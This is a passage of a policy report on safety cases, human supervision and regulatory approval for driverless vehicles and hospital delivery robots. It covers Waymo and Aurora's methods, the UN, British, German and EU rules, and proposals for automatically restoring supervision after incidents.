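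Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, because separate records would be too small to give clear results. It relies on other tests to decide whether each new version is ready. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the whole programme's effect on road safety, but one bad release could go unnoticed in the average for months. The yearly figures from Teoh and colleagues give some reassurance. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, although chance or a different mix of cities could explain the drop.

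Moving to a new place weakens the evidence in a similar way. By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had driven 555,000 miles without a driver in Austin and had two police-reportable crashes, a rate 3% above that of human drivers. With only two crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high. That was too uncertain to be a reason for alarm, and even zero crashes over so few miles would not have been a reason for confidence. After 21 million miles in the city, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

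Waymo's safety record does not cover some driving conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the company's cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow, and its published rates cover only surface streets because it has driven too few miles on freeways. More miles in Phoenix would not provide the missing evidence on snow or freeways.

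Insurers have a method for using a record that is only partly relevant. In its simplest form, credibility weighting gives

estimated rate = Z × old record + (1 − Z) × cautious starting rate

where Z runs from 0, for a record that says nothing about the new place, to 1, for one that applies in full. With Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles as the old record, the human rate of 3.77 as the starting rate and Z = 0.5, the estimate for a new city is 2.2. The company then updates the estimate as it collects local miles. Choosing Z takes judgement. It could be close to 1 for another dry city with wide streets, but should be close to 0 for a first winter on snow, or for a hospital robot that has only ever worked on level floors and now has to carry its load down a ramp.

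## What must a safety case show at each level?

A safety case has to show what keeps people safe in the exact arrangement in which the robot will work. While an operator drives or watches the robot, part of the argument is that the operator will stop it if something goes wrong. Once the operator leaves, the company has to replace that part with claims about the robot itself. The company usually writes the case and holds most of the evidence, so the value of the case depends heavily on who checks it and how much of the evidence they can see.

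### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The top claim of a safety case is that the system is safe enough for a stated use. This is too broad to test, so engineers break it into smaller claims until each can rest directly on evidence, such as test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports each claim. A claim made without justification becomes an assumption, as *Towards Identifying and Closing Gaps in Assurance of Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2020) points out.

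One branch of the hospital robot's case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the robot stops before it reaches a person who comes into view at least 1 metre ahead.
- **Evidence:** in tests at 1 metre per second, the robot always stopped within 0.6 metres of a dummy coming into view.
- **Argument:** 0.6 metres is less than 1 metre, which leaves a margin of 40 cm.
- **Assumption:** the floor is dry.

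Engineers often draw these branches as a tree, using a notation that Kelly developed in 1998. A sample tree in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) depends on the assumption "All hazards have been identified". No developer can be certain of that, so it's a good assumption for a reviewer to check first.

Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which suggest that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken its support. A record of the robot bumping a patient's foot could rebut the claim above. A reviewer could undercut it by noting that cleaners mop the corridors during the day. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, it needs 1.1 metres to stop and hits the person.

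The developer might answer this objection by showing that damp floors barely affect the brakes. Otherwise, the developer could make the robot slow to 0.7 metres per second on wet floors, which brings the stopping distance back below 0.6 metres. Some doubt may remain, for example about whether the robot always recognises a wet floor, and the developer must then state it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies this method to AI models, treats a case as failed if nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt.

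*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each objection's reasoning, assumptions and possible harm, especially when the developer dismisses the objection. Suppose the hospital dismissed the objection about wet floors because its cleaners worked only at night. If that reason is written down, someone can reopen the question when the cleaning schedule changes.

A safety case can be weak even when each of its claims is plausible. If the top claim depends on 20 independent claims and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real claims are rarely independent, and the 95% is a matter of judgement. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such figures to make a case look rigorous. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding claims that need better evidence than for scoring the whole case.

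### From "the operator will stop it" to "it will stop itself"

The top claim in the hospital robot's safety case has the same form at every level of autonomy: the robot is acceptably safe carrying supplies on these floors, at up to 1 metre per second, in this arrangement. Most claims about the brakes, battery and load also stay the same. The claims that change are those about what happens when a visitor steps into the robot's path.

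In direct teleoperation, the claim is that a qualified operator will see the visitor and stop the robot over the data link. This depends on further claims about the camera view, the operator's performance throughout a shift, and the link's maximum delay and security. The robot must also stop somewhere safe if the link fails. These claims must be consistent with each other. For example, at 1 metre per second, with a link delay of 0.3 seconds, a reaction time of 1 second and a braking distance of 0.5 metres, the robot travels 1.8 metres before it stops, so the operator must be able to see a visitor at least that far ahead.

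Under shared control, the developer must claim that either the operator or the robot's veto will stop the robot, and that neither can cancel the other's stop by mistake. The evidence has to show that the veto detects people and also checks blended commands, and that the operator always knows who has control. The operator and the veto do not count as independent safeguards if both rely on the same camera.

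Under supervised autonomy, the safety case should show that the robot stops by itself and that the supervisor catches enough of its failures. For example, if supervisors catch 90% of dangerous errors in time, the robot can make ten dangerous errors per million hours and still meet a limit of one harmful failure per million hours. The case therefore needs claims about both the robot's error rate and the supervisor's attention, including when a failure triggers no alert.

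With remote assistance, nobody is watching when the visitor appears, so the robot has to meet the limit of one per million without help. The safety case must also show that the robot asks for help when it should, waits safely for an answer, and rarely causes harm because of a wrong one. These claims replace the one about the supervisor's attention. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) adds that a vehicle must be able to interpret guidance without ambiguity. For example, an assistant looking through the rear camera might tell the robot to wait "on the left" and mean the left of the picture, which is the robot's right.

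The safety case must also state exactly what the remote person's input does. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) points out that the design of the workplace does not determine whether someone is assisting or driving. A reviewer therefore can't tell which claims apply just by looking at the workplace.

For unattended autonomy, the safety case must show that the robot detects its own failures, reaches a minimal risk condition from anywhere it may work, and creates no new danger while it waits there. None of the supporting claims may rely on a person whose job is to help. The hardest part may be listing the unwritten things operators used to do. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, observes that laboratory safety rules assume people are present to recognise warning signs, and that engineers must build this knowledge into the system when those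 people leave. In the hospital, a supervisor might have noticed a leaking bottle on the robot's tray and called the robot back, although no procedure mentioned leaks. The company can look for such habits in its intervention logs and by watching supervisors at work.

| Arrangement | Main hazards | Points of intervention | Evidence required | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct teleoperation | Late or incomplete video; operator mistakes; a lost or hijacked link | The operator, at any moment while the link works; then the robot's automatic stop | Delay from camera to brakes along the whole route; link-loss and security tests; operators' performance late in a shift | A slower network, a higher speed, or operators trained on a different robot |
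| Shared control | A veto that misses a person or blocks a safe command; a wrong guess about the operator's goal; confusion over who has control | The operator, within the limits the robot sets; the veto, on every command | Tests with dangerous, harmless and misleading commands; tests of each handover | New veto or goal-guessing software, or operators who override the veto out of habit |
| Supervised autonomy | A silent robot error while the supervisor is inattentive | The supervisor, between noticing the error and the last moment to stop | The robot's error rate, including errors that supervisors corrected; the share of staged failures they catch in time on normal shifts | Longer shifts, more robots per supervisor, or failures so rare that attention drops |
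| Remote assistance | A robot that fails to ask; a wrong answer; many robots waiting at once | The assistant, only after a request; the robot, by rejecting bad advice | Missed requests in a sample of ordinary trips; the rate of wrong "go" answers; the robot's response to deliberately wrong answers; simulated surges | More robots per assistant, new types of question, or assistants who start to drive |
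| Unattended autonomy | An undetected failure; the wrong fallback; a stop that blocks other people | The robot's own monitors and fallback; bystanders may help, but the case cannot rely on them | Deliberate faults; fallback from the worst starting points; operation without human help | A retrained controller, a new floor or load, or the discovery that staff had been rescuing robots informally |

Even a major improvement to the robot can invalidate the safety case for supervised autonomy if supervisors then watch it less closely, so the company should repeat its staged failures after any such change.

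### Aurora's two safety cases

Aurora, the driverless truck company, has published a framework that shows how claims change when the operator leaves. Its top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into five claims:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle is safe in normal driving.
- **Fail-safe:** it is safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company evaluates and resolves the safety problems it identifies.
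- **Resilient:** the vehicle is safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the company as a whole deserves trust.

*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), written by two Aurora employees, describes separate safety cases for driving with and without an operator on board. The case with an operator emphasises how the company hires, trains and certifies operators and monitors their attention. For driving without an operator, Aurora removes most of these claims and adds others, including a claim that the truck can reach a minimal risk condition by itself after detecting a fault.

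Even minor claims can stop applying when a vehicle no longer has an operator. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) gives the example of a claim that only qualified operators have access to the vehicles and their keys. A stranger could still get into the cab, so another claim has to cover that danger. A company that deletes operator claims should check whether the hazard behind each one remains.

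The framework uses two types of evidence. Product evidence, such as test results, concerns the truck. Process evidence, such as an audit report, shows that staff produced the product evidence carefully. Aurora deliberately left open how its teams should prove each claim, so that it could adopt a better standard without rewriting the argument. But this means a reader can't tell from the framework how safe a truck must be to count as "acceptably safe."

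Aurora's trucks can still request advice from remote assistants, so its safety case for driving without an operator on board corresponds to the remote assistance level. Aurora would need to tailor the case again before it could remove the assistants.

### What do the standards cover?

Three safety standards for autonomous road vehicles differ in scope. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electronics and software, such as a brake controller that crashes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as a laser scanner that cannot detect glass. The Cruise car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it created a hazard of this type. UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, covers the safety case as a whole.

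ISO 26262 rates faults partly by "controllability", the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. A fault that makes the steering pull slightly to one side is less serious if a driver can easily correct it. When a vehicle no longer has a driver, engineers have to reassess every fault whose rating relied on such a correction. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo's account of its method, notes that the concept does not yet give credit for corrections that the automated vehicle makes itself.

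ISO 26262, as quoted in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), defines a safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and satisfied by evidence from development. This works well for a brake controller with a fixed specification but is harder to apply to a learned driving system, because nobody can list everything the system should do in every street. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for SAE Levels 3 to 5 and recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083, a newer standard for automated driving. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) similarly argues that manufacturers can no longer make their case just by collecting the documents that standards require.

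UL 4600 requires a safety case based on claims and gives developers long lists of topics to consider. Its scope statement, in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case. Koopman, who helped UL develop the standard, said this approach gives developers flexibility without overly constraining a fast-changing technology. But two companies can follow UL 4600 and still accept very different levels of risk.

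The standard also gives a company little help while an operator still supervises the robot, and much more once the robot runs without one. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the standard as covering products that operate without human supervision. According to Beuse and Lieu, the omission of road tests of prototypes with supervising operators was deliberate, so Aurora had to write its own claims for those tests.

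A hospital robot fits these standards even less well. The first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included extensive lists for light road vehicles, with no specific attempt to cover other machines. A robot company can borrow its structure but would have to add hazards such as blocking a resuscitation team.

### Where do the robot standards leave learned behaviour?

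ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, does not apply to the hospital robot because it excludes medical and healthcare robots, as well as service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). The 2025 edition seems to have added little about learned behaviour. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards body ANSI, lists functional safety, cybersecurity and robots that work alongside people among the main changes, but not machine learning.

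Some of its principles would still be useful in a hospital. ANSI describes a lockable mode selector that allows only one mode of control in each position. This could reduce confusion over who is in charge of a robot that switches between teleoperation and autonomy, although it would not suit a robot that has to hand over control within a second.

ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is a closer match. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the second edition, which will replace the 2014 edition and had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. The new edition covers personal and commercial robots but is not intended for medical ones. A robot that carries bed linen probably falls within its scope, but one that handles patients might not.

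ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) has a clause on "Autonomous decisions and actions" that is at most two pages long, including its parts on design, protective measures, information for users and verification. That is enough space to state a general duty to make a robot's decisions safe, but it leaves little room for problems specific to learned behaviour, such as which situations the training data must include, which tests to repeat after retraining and how to set a failure detector's threshold.

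A robot can stay within every speed and force limit and still hand a patient the wrong medicine. Until the standards become more specific, the company's own safety case has to cover such mistakes, and a certificate of compliance is not enough to show that it does.

### Can a company judge its own robot?

An obvious objection to safety cases is that the company that profits from removing the operator also writes the argument that doing so is safe. Waymo tries to reduce this conflict of interest by having a team that did not develop its safety methods write the case. Experts on each method check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar separation for each software release. The people responsible for each test method report their results, a committee of senior leaders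 makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. These checks should catch honest mistakes, but they don't remove the conflict of interest, because everyone involved works for Waymo.

The usual reply is independent assessment, but its value depends on what the assessor examines. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching remote assistants at work, and confirmed that both programmes followed industry guidance. By mid-January 2026, Waymo's assistants had fallen behind during the San Francisco blackout, and one had given the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

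The audit may have been correct, since a company can follow the guidance on training and staffing and still have too few assistants for a blackout. But it shows only that Waymo has a careful process for arguing that its cars are safe, which is weaker evidence than an outsider's finding that the argument succeeds. The truck developer Torc describes a more demanding review, in which a third party also judges whether the evidence for each claim is adequate. Hospitals should ask for this type of review when they buy a robot.

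Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already believes, can mislead even honest safety-case writers. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's concerns that companies may write their cases after finishing the design and include only favourable information. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives an example of confirmation bias from the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that people working on its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A hospital could make the same mistake after a year without robot accidents, particularly if supervisors had been preventing them.

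Waymo's safety case gives each argument a column for its limitations and another for counterarguments. Its writers have to name the alternatives they rejected and explain why. This is better than a case without objections, but writers may choose objections that they can easily answer. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stronger remedy, a "countercase" that argues that the top claim is false. For the hospital robot, a separate team with access to the same logs would try to show that it is not safe on these floors. The team should start early, because *Assurance 2.0* notes that outside reviewers mostly arrive towards the end, when changes are presumably expensive. *CoDefeater* explores whether language models can help by suggesting objections that the engineers have missed.

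### Secret evidence and public results

Outsiders often cannot see the evidence behind a safety case. Waymo calls its 2023 paper "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the paper's safety case template links to internal documents. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues list twelve criteria for approving a release but no numerical targets, because they want industry and regulators to agree first on how to measure the remaining risk. This is a weak reason for keeping Waymo's targets private, though it is a good reason not to impose them on other companies.

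One of the twelve criteria compares a car's improper stops and strandings, including delays to other vehicles, with target rates. Waymo published this criterion seven months before the blackout, so the company had already recognised this type of harm. Without the target rates, outsiders can't tell whether the stalled cars in San Francisco exceeded them or whether the rates had never accounted for a blackout.

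Companies have legitimate secrets, such as security weaknesses that an attacker could use. An independent assessor can examine these in confidence while the company publishes its claims, targets and results. Beuse and Lieu think every developer should share its safety case openly, although they oppose a legal duty to have one. Aurora released a 75-page safety report before its driverless launch in Texas, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*.

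Results after release can also test a safety case whose evidence is secret. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes Waymo's public crash data as a check on the predictions the company made before deployment. Waymo's twelve criteria include monitoring the cars in service, with full or partial suspension as a possible response to a new risk. But crash totals are too broad to test most individual claims, so each important claim needs its own indicator, with a limit the company sets before release.

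Suppose the hospital company claims that at most one remote answer in 10,000 wrongly tells a robot to go. Its 300 robots send about 108,000 requests a month, and reviewers check a random 5% of the answers. If the claim is true, they should find about one such error every two months, and the chance of finding three or more in one month is only about 2%. If they do find three or more, the company should treat the claim as doubtful, stop the robots from acting on that type of answer, and find out what has changed.

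## Who approves the removal of the operator, and when must supervision return?

Several authorities usually share the decision to remove the operator from a road vehicle, and they can withdraw their approval. In Europe, the manufacturer of a hospital delivery robot mostly certifies its own machine, and no public authority decides whether a particular ward still needs a supervisor. The newest road rules barely cover remote assistants, although today's driverless fleets depend on them.

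### What the UN forum adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They share the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, but differ in legal force. A UN Regulation binds the places that apply it, such as Japan and the EU, which recognise each other's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and others may turn into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so only has to tell the forum why (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

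Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July still calls the text a draft and gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it was expected to take effect about a month after the vote.

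Both texts cover systems that can do all the driving, which means SAE Level 3 and above. Manufacturers have four main duties:

- **Safety management system:** the manufacturer needs processes for controlling risk throughout the system's life, and auditors check them.
- **Safety case:** the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
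- **Credible tests:** the evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is realistic enough to rely on.
- **Reporting in service:** the manufacturer monitors its vehicles after release and reports serious safety events. A recorder on board stores the relevant data.

These duties leave much to the reviewer's judgement, and Sidley notes that the draft Global Technical Regulation set no quantitative performance requirements. This is reasonable, because no fixed set of tests could cover every street and manufacturers might tune their systems to pass it. But two authorities could read the same safety case and disagree, and under Regulation 185 the more lenient one's approval would also count in the other's country. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive another country's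 approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it.

Britain has since pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them and some assessment instructions match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafters sent a guidance document to the forum's November 2026 session to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

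### Features with and without a fallback user

The UN rules divide automated driving features into two types. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over on request, while an ADSF-2 feature does not. The type depends on the feature's design, so a car with a person in the driver's seat can still have an ADSF-2 feature.

An ADSF-1 feature has to check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. The handover proposals of October 2026 would tighten these checks. If nobody responds, the feature must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition itself. An ADSF-2 feature has to reach that condition without relying on anyone. Safety evidence for both types therefore has to cover the automatic stop, but only ADSF-1 evidence also has to cover the handover.

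The two types may respond differently to the police. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, an ADSF-1 feature may follow an officer's instruction by handing control to the fallback user. Manufacturers may also rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive, as happened with the Waymo car at the shooting in Austin.

The rules specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or exactly where it stops. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the expected result as a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. An earlier draft of the guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that SAE objected and proposed requiring both types of feature to aim to stop in a safe place after leaving their operational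 design domain.

SAE's wording is safer because an ADSF-2 vehicle may have nobody on board who could move it. But the drafters also dropped a passage comparing the two types because they had not fully explored how the fallbacks would differ (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The question of what a vehicle must do after it has stopped was the most important one for the ambulance crews stuck behind robotaxis in San Francisco, and Britain still listed it as open in September 2026.

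### The gap on remote support

The text of Regulation 185 put to the vote used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only one kind of remote support, remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. In October 2026 Britain proposed sorting the terms into four categories. The last column of the table below compares these categories with the arrangements described earlier.

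| Britain's category | What the remote person does | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated feature until someone lifts the order | None, because autonomous operation ends |
| Remote fleet management | Observes vehicles without driving them | Unattended autonomy, if nobody has a duty to respond |
| Remote assistance | Gives information while the system keeps driving | Remote assistance |
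| Remote driving | Drives the vehicle | Direct teleoperation |

A remote supervisor who watches one vehicle continuously and must take over when it makes a mistake does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The supervisor resembles a fleet manager while watching and a remote driver after taking over, but neither label covers the duty to take over in time, which the safety case depends on.

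Control rooms also mix the categories. A list of remote intervention functions from France's transport ministry, DGITM (2024), includes managing a change of operating mode, operating automated loading equipment, and talking to passengers, police and emergency crews. One person might do all of these in an hour, so regulators will probably have to attach duties to functions instead of job titles.

Britain suggests agreeing on the categories and definitions first, then adding them to the rules without new requirements. Requirements might follow later, including one on how a vehicle must perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive. The San Francisco blackout showed why that requirement is needed, and it should not wait for perfect definitions. The working group expects intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Until then, an authority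 can still ask what happens when no remote assistant responds, because the safety case must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, but the rules don't specify what answer is acceptable.

The United States is at a similar stage. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on topics for new federal guidance, including a chapter called "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight". It will take comments until 31 July 2027 and may extend the deadline. The guidance will be voluntary.

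### Who approves each step in California, Britain and Germany?

In the United States, federal approval of a vehicle is separate from permission to operate it. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can exempt a vehicle that lacks equipment such as a steering wheel. In July 2026, Amazon's Zoox received federal approval to charge for rides in its robotaxi, which has no manual controls, but it still needed state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not provided detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads.

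California approves the removal of the driver in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for driverless testing and a third for deployment, meaning use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issues separate permits for carrying passengers with and without a driver. For driverless testing, the manufacturer has to certify that the vehicle has a communication link to a remote operator, so California's "driverless" permits don't authorize unattended operation.

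Cities have little say in this process. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their paid driverless services in San Francisco over the objections of the city, which had to deal with stalled robotaxis but could not block the permit.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives more of the decision to one authority, the Secretary of State, who may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously while anyone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company therefore cannot use an attentive supervisor to make up for a system that isn't safe enough by itself, although it may still employ remote assistants. If the vehicle needs no one on board to take charge, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys.

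The government plans to bring the full British scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, and companies can run pilots before then. *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, official guidance for emergency services, describes the evidence that applicants must provide on the vehicle, the safety case, the safety management system and the service operator. Assessing the operator as well is better than approving the vehicle alone, because the same robotaxi is riskier with a badly staffed control room. The Law Commission (2023), which advises on law reform, proposed a separate licence for companies that drive vehicles remotely.

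Germany has allowed driverless vehicles since 2021, but only with a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. In this report's terms, German law permits remote assistance but not unattended autonomy.

| Decision | California | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
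| Is the vehicle suitable? | The manufacturer certifies it, and NHTSA handles exemptions | The Secretary of State authorises it as self-driving | The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants an operating permit |
| Can it run without a driver? | The DMV, at separate stages for testing and deployment | The Secretary of State, with a licensed operator for vehicles that need nobody in charge on board | The same federal authority, with a technical supervisor |
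| Where can it run, or carry passengers? | The DMV approves the area and the CPUC the passenger service | Ministers issue passenger permits, and local taxi authorities must consent to taxi-like services | The authority responsible under state law approves the area |

California's staged permits make it easiest to restore supervision, because a company that loses its driverless permits may keep its permit to test with a driver. Germany's divided approval process is better at catching local problems, since an authority that knows the operating area has to approve it. Britain's system is the easiest to hold to account, but a mistake by one minister could affect the whole country.

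### EU rules for other robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function, through which a person monitors it remotely from time to time. Annex III sets these conditions:

- The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, and alerts about dangers that require intervention.
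- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's safety devices are working.
- The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

This is stricter than the road rules in one respect, because the machine has to stop if it loses its connection to the supervisor. It also limits what the supervisor can do. A supervisor could stop a delivery robot or park it by a wall, but could not tell it which of two boxes to pick up, because that would not be one of the listed commands. The words "where relevant" leave it open to dispute which robots need a supervisor at all.

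In most cases the manufacturer does its own assessment of the machine and applies the CE mark. An independent body must be involved if, for example, a component with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour performs a safety function. Nobody inspects each hospital before the robot arrives. The hospital still has duties as an employer, but no equivalent of the DMV asks it for a safety case before it stops supervising the robot.

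The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override them and stop them safely. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to trained people with the authority to carry it out. How closely they watch depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Because someone must always hold this role, a high-risk system apparently cannot run fully unattended.

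The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Whether a robot is high-risk depends on the criteria in Article 6. Working near people or in healthcare does not by itself make it high-risk, as Eide and Holt (2026) point out in *ARC*.

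### A permit for one robot, one task and one site

Eide and Holt propose a scheme, Autonomous Robotics Compliance (ARC), to fill the gap between certifying a robot and deploying it on a ward. ARC would have three stages: a test of the AI model, an assessment of the whole robot by independent reviewers, and authorisation of one identified robot for one type of task at one site. Their company, Wybe Labs, wrote the second and third stages, and no standards body or regulator has adopted either.

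The scheme has six levels, from teleoperation (A0) through assisted execution (A1), supervised autonomy (A2), conditional autonomy (A3) and limited high autonomy (A4) to open autonomy (A5). The closest human contact in the task limits the level:

| Contact | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moving boxes in a closed storeroom | No limit from contact |
| Proximity and interaction | Delivering a meal | No limit from contact |
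| Physical assistance | Helping a patient to stand | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical action | Taking blood | A1, as an instrument of a healthcare professional |

Other conditions can lower the limit further. A robot that learns on site can reach A3 at most, and one that learns from the rest of its fleet can normally reach only A2. Evidence from a hospital does not count towards permission to work in a private home.

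A robot cannot be approved at A5, which would have neither supervision nor limits on where and how the robot works. Eide and Holt argue that the available evidence cannot support such approval. A robot that runs without a supervisor in a closed storeroom might still qualify for A4. However, ARC's mandatory response to a problem ends with the robot notifying a responsible person and waiting for help, so even A4 is not strictly unattended autonomy.

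In one worked example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home scores 857 on average but only 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750, so it starts at A2. Separate scores make sense here because a polite robot that rarely breaks rules can still fail when someone leaves a wheelchair across its route.

To move up to A3, the robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, a correct response to at least 98% of problems, and no unresolved near miss, minor injury or anything worse. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated these thresholds. The intervention limit allows only one intervention in 400 hours, which is too little data to show that the robot's true rate is within the limit. By the rule of three, even 400 hours with no interventions cannot rule out a rate of 0.75 per 100 hours, three times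 the limit. A robot that needs help four times as often as the limit allows would still pass the intervention requirement about 9% of the time.

### Should a robot lose a level automatically?

Under ARC, a robot that no longer meets its conditions is automatically suspended and drops one level. A minor injury or near miss also triggers suspension. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, cancels the authorisation.

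The best argument for restoring supervision automatically is that the people who would otherwise decide have reasons to wait. A hospital that has reassigned its supervisors will be tempted to treat a third near miss as bad luck, which is harder to do if a limit was set in advance.

Past decisions to restore supervision were slower. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 24 October, 22 days after another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the DMV suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. Cruise returned to the road in Arizona in 2024 with people behind the wheel again.

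An automatic rule could have removed Cruise's permission within hours, but only if the authority had known what had happened. Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash report to NHTSA. Automatic demotion also gives companies a reason to under-report, particularly if a single near miss can suspend a robot. The data should therefore go straight from the robot to someone outside the company, and companies should face lighter consequences for reporting a near miss than for concealing one.

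Uber's case shows another form of demotion. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the fatal crash in Tempe. When Uber resumed autonomous testing in Pittsburgh that December, it put two employees in the front of each car, restoring a safeguard it had removed before the crash, when it cut the number to one.

The test would also demote many good robots by chance. Suppose 300 hospital robots each need help half as often as ARC allows and must pass the same test again every 400 hours. About 9% would have two or more interventions in that time, so around 27 robots would lose a level in each round. Pooling results from robots with the same software and similar wards would reduce these false demotions, but it could hide one faulty robot.

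A real fault in shared software would be a bigger problem, because all 300 robots might drop to supervised autonomy at once. If one person can supervise five robots, the hospitals would suddenly need 60 supervisors instead of five remote assistants. Most of the robots would have to stop, and nurses would carry the supplies. Recruiting untrained supervisors would not solve this, as Bainbridge warned.

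Dropping a level of autonomy helps only if the person who returns can deal with the fault. A safety driver could have kept the Cruise car from pulling over with someone underneath it. But a remote driver would be little help to a robot whose cameras keep failing, since the driver relies on the same cameras. That robot should stop working until someone repairs it. If a robot has trouble only on ramps, keeping it off ramps may be safer than having a bored supervisor watch it everywhere. In 2025, California's DMV proposed adding milder measures like this to its powers, including limits on area, speed, weather and fleet size.

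The restriction should take effect automatically after a serious event, once the robot has reached a safe place, but a person outside the company's operations team should decide when to lift it. Otherwise a robot could regain its level of autonomy after a few weeks without another event, even if the fault is still there. The permit should also require the company to show, before it removes its supervisors, how many trained people it could bring back within a day and which robots it would stop if there were too few.
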